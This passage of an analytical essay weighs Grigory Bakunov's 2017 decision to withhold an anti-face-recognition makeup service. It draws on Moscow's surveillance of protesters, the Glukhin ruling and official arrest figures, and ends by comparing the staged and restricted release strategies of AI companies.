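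Thieves do attack face checks, apparently with cruder tools. In *Face Hunting*, an anonymous forum poster called root writes that, according to the identity-checking company ID.me, thousands of people had tried masks and mannequins. The post is a weak source, but the choice of tools is plausible because a mask, unlike a few lines of paint, can change the shape of a face.

The argument about police is stronger, because a person hiding from them only needs to avoid being recognised. A wanted person had little to gain from makeup while the cameras were poor, but had more to gain as the system improved. Officers also became more likely to suspect a disguise. In April 2026 police in St Petersburg stopped a rock singer whom the recognition system had mistaken for the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon, and one officer felt his face and hair for makeup or a wig, according to Militarnyi's *Russia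 Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*.

No crime committed with adversarial makeup seems to be on record. Experts interviewed by Communications of the ACM disagreed about how well such makeup works but agreed that its use was not yet widespread. The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that criminals don't use it, because successful uses would go unnoticed. But if criminals were using it, some would probably have been caught, and those cases would have been reported.

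### The painted faces of February 2020

People stare at such makeup, which is one obvious reason for a fugitive to avoid it, but a group of Moscow activists wanted the attention. Their project, Sledui ("Follow"), was run by students under the artist Katrin Nenasheva. In their manifesto, they demanded to know who would hold information about the people on camera and how it would be used. They published instructions on Telegram for bright, asymmetric patterns with thick black marks.

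On 9 February 2020 several members met at noon beside the presidential administration building to paint their faces before a march through central Moscow. RFE/RL (2020) reported that police detained them in less than 20 minutes. Nenasheva posted the news from a police car. The group then cancelled a two o'clock lecture where it had planned to teach others how to apply the paint.

This episode shows that a conspicuous design offers no protection once an officer is standing in front of the wearer, because the officer can ask for a name. It did not test the paint against the cameras, since the activists had gathered openly outside a government building, where officers could find them without any software. It also does not show that police would have stopped a lone pedestrian with a painted face in a quiet suburb. Bakunov's design had only a few lines, but he also called it futuristic, and it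 would probably have attracted attention too.

Sledui's activists managed without Bakunov's algorithm, since their makeup could serve its main purpose as a protest even if it didn't block face recognition. The Moscow Times, which put the group's Telegram following at just over 240, reported that Nenasheva described the makeup as protection "for a few minutes" and as a symbol of disobedience. A commentator quoted on Schneier on Security similarly called anti-recognition clothing a visible sign of resistance, even when the designs work imperfectly.

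### Whether withholding it kept it from anyone

Bakunov withheld the service but publicised in his post that an algorithm could design such makeup, and the account on ict.az names the type of algorithm. A competent programmer could have started from that information, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers had already published their method.

More methods followed. In 2019 two Moscow researchers, Komkov and Petiushko, showed in *AdvHat* that a carefully designed rectangular sticker on a hat could fool ArcFace, the network that the corridor study later used. A sticker needs no makeup artist, and the wearer can take it off in a second. The corridor study's team published its makeup method too, and Ben-Gurion University publicized the result in *Researchers Defeated Advanced Facial Recognition Tech Using Makeup*. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues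 devised 120 ways to dodge recognition and tested 50 in the laboratory, where 19 worked. They used those 19 to develop seven disguises, which they first tried on 14 people walking through a test area.

Bakunov's silence did not keep the knowledge from others for long. Still, the FindFace case supports his decision not to release a ready-made service, because it shows that making a known technique easy to use can make its abuse common. N-Tech.Lab's algorithm already existed in 2015, but the harassment of women began only after the app made it available to everyone.

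Withholding a convenient product excludes people who lack skill or money, whatever their intentions. A gang that expects to earn millions can hire a programmer and a makeup artist, but a student on the way to a demonstration probably can't. Bakunov's decision would have stopped casual offenders, who may well outnumber the organised ones, but it would also have stopped nearly all the ordinary people who didn't want cameras to identify them.

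### What happened to the people on camera

The case for those people became much stronger after 2017. Only a few thousand of Moscow's cameras scanned for faces that year. By 2021, according to the city government, algorithms were processing video from 125,000 cameras. Human Rights Watch reported in *Russia*, its 2021 statement on the system, that no Russian law regulated face recognition outside banking.

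By then, police had used face recognition against demonstrators. After the January 2021 protests over Navalny's arrest, media reported that recognition data had led to the detention and prosecution of more than a dozen participants and passers-by. Some people said police had stopped them before the protest because they were on a list of people who had repeatedly joined unsanctioned protests.

Moscow's facial recognition system led to at least 43 arrests in the metro on Russia Day, 12 June 2022, and police told some of the activists that they had been marked for arrest that day (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system*, 2022). The city had first tried the cameras on a Russia Day crowd five years earlier.

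The best-documented case is Nikolay Glukhin's. In 2019 he rode the metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed activist, holding a banner about facing up to five years for peaceful protests. Police arrested him several days later, and he was fined 20,000 rubles (about €200) for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration, according to Privacy International's *ECtHR rules Russian use of facial recognition illegal*.

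Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition to find him, since Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) accepted his claim anyway. It could find no other explanation for how quickly police had identified him, and the government had never explicitly denied using the technology.

In its summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), the court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. His protest had endangered nobody, and the court considered the processing of his data particularly intrusive. In the full judgment, *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it added that using facial recognition to arrest peaceful protesters could deter others from protesting, and that live facial recognition required especially strong safeguards. Digital Watch's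 *ECtHR ruled that intrusive facial recognition technology violates freedom of expression* notes that the ruling came despite Russia's withdrawal from the European Convention on Human Rights. The withdrawal left the court with little power over Moscow's use of facial recognition.

In the same month, the European Union sanctioned two of the system's suppliers, Tevian and NTechLab (also spelled N-Tech.Lab), the maker of FindFace, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch based co helps Russia develop facial recognition software used to track*. The system kept growing. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) describes a secret Kremlin plan to link camera networks across Russia and analyse their video with NTechLab's software.

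By 2026 migrants were a major target of face recognition in Moscow. Аргументы Недели's *Благодаря электронной системе распознавания лиц в московском метро за несколько часов задержали* (2026) reported that the technology had led to the detention of 140 migrants in the metro within a few hours that August. Moscow's biometric system for controlling migrants' entry and movements was also being extended to 11 other regions, according to Москва 24's *Собянин* (2026).

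People with no interest in politics also had reasons to avoid the cameras. Human Rights Watch describes a man whom police detained, searched and fingerprinted in the metro in October 2020 because the system had matched him to a wanted man. The detained man said it had compared his face with a rough composite sketch. An activist bought a month's record of her own movements, leaked from the city's system, so a stalker could have bought it too. Umberto Bacchi, writing for Context, quotes the city's information technology department as saying that its recordings contain only images, not personal data, and that giving outsiders access is a crime. A Moscow court also ruled that the system did not violate citizens' privacy.

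### The authorities' case

Officials defend the cameras by citing the number of people they help catch. In November 2026 the mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, told President Putin that face recognition had helped police detain more than 18,600 people on the federal wanted list since 2021 and find more than 2,300 missing people, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Собянин представил Путину ИИ-сервисы, помогающие управлять мегаполисом*. Putin said the system greatly helped to reduce crime in the capital, according to Lenta.ru's *Путин объяснил снижение преступности в Москве* (2026).

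The first figure works out at a little over 3,000 detentions a year. That roughly fits an older figure from officials, who said the metro's system detected 221 wanted suspects in July 2021, a rate of about 2,650 a year. In August 2026 Sobyanin gave a far higher number, more than 30,000 in one year, according to Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. That number was for Sfera, the transport surveillance system, which by then operated in 60 regions, so the two claims needn't conflict.

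Sobyanin also said that car thefts, robberies and burglaries in Moscow had fallen many times over, and gave the police most of the credit. These totals don't show how many of the people detained would have been caught without the cameras, or how many had done anything dangerous. The recognition database also includes Ukrainians whom Moscow wants to arrest, such as Gordon. But some of those 18,600 people were surely violent, and a makeup service that hid them would have done harm.

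### Weighing the two sides

The makeup would work about equally well for fugitives and for everyone else, so a better design would increase both the harm and the benefit. Whether selling it would do more harm than good therefore depends mainly on who the customers are. If 10 out of 1,000 customers were dangerous fugitives, selling it would do more harm than good only if hiding one fugitive outweighed protecting 99 other people. If 200 were fugitives, hiding one would only have to outweigh protecting four others, and Bakunov's caution would be much easier to justify. Nobody knows the real proportion, and he gave no estimate.

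The makeup would probably have given those other people only limited protection. The activists arrested on Russia Day were travelling by metro, so they would have needed to wear it on ordinary journeys, perhaps for weeks, and not just at a protest. Glukhin was carrying a life-sized cardboard man, which could have made him recognisable even with his face disguised. Moscow was also planning to track people by height, build and clothing when their faces were not visible, and face paint would not prevent that.

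By 2022 a design also had to get past four recognition algorithms, which processed the same video simultaneously. The city combined their results with a formula it did not publish. If makeup fooled each algorithm 70% of the time, independently, the wearer would avoid an alert 24% of the time (0.7⁴) under a rule that any single match raised one, and more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴) under a rule that all four had to match. Real algorithms tend to make similar mistakes, so the gap would be narrower, but a customer could not have known which rule applied.

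When Bakunov withheld the algorithm in 2017, the benefit of releasing it and the harm he wanted to avoid were both modest and uncertain. Later evidence makes the lost benefit look larger than it did at the time, but does not make the crimes he feared look like a larger risk.

### Between release and silence

Two AI companies later took a more gradual approach to products they thought people could misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent Brown University graduates had published a replica.

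Anthropic restricted access instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable, which had strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, to the general public, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos.

Bakunov could have borrowed something from either approach, though both had drawbacks. He could have tested the makeup on volunteers and published the success rate without the designs, so that the police and the public would know how much to worry. He could have warned the banks, which would have addressed half of his stated concern. Warning N-Tech.Lab as well would have helped stop fugitives from evading recognition this way, but also protesters.

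If the service had been restricted to journalists and human-rights groups, somebody would have had to vet the customers. The service would also have needed their photographs, because the algorithm started from a picture of the face. Police could then have demanded this collection of portraits of people who wanted to avoid Moscow's cameras. A program that ran on the customer's own computer would have avoided that problem, but Bakunov could never have recalled it, and a thief could have adapted it for impersonation.

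Bakunov was working on a side project, so he couldn't be expected to run a release programme like OpenAI's. But he could easily have published a test result, and doing so without the designs would not have made the public any less safe.

Bakunov made his decision early, more than a year and a half before OpenAI held back GPT-2. He wasn't the first to face the question, since the Carnegie Mellon team had to decide whether to publish its glasses in 2016 and went ahead. It would be an overstatement to say that later events proved him right. The decision also looks premature, because he seems to have made it before anyone had tried the makeup on a street camera.
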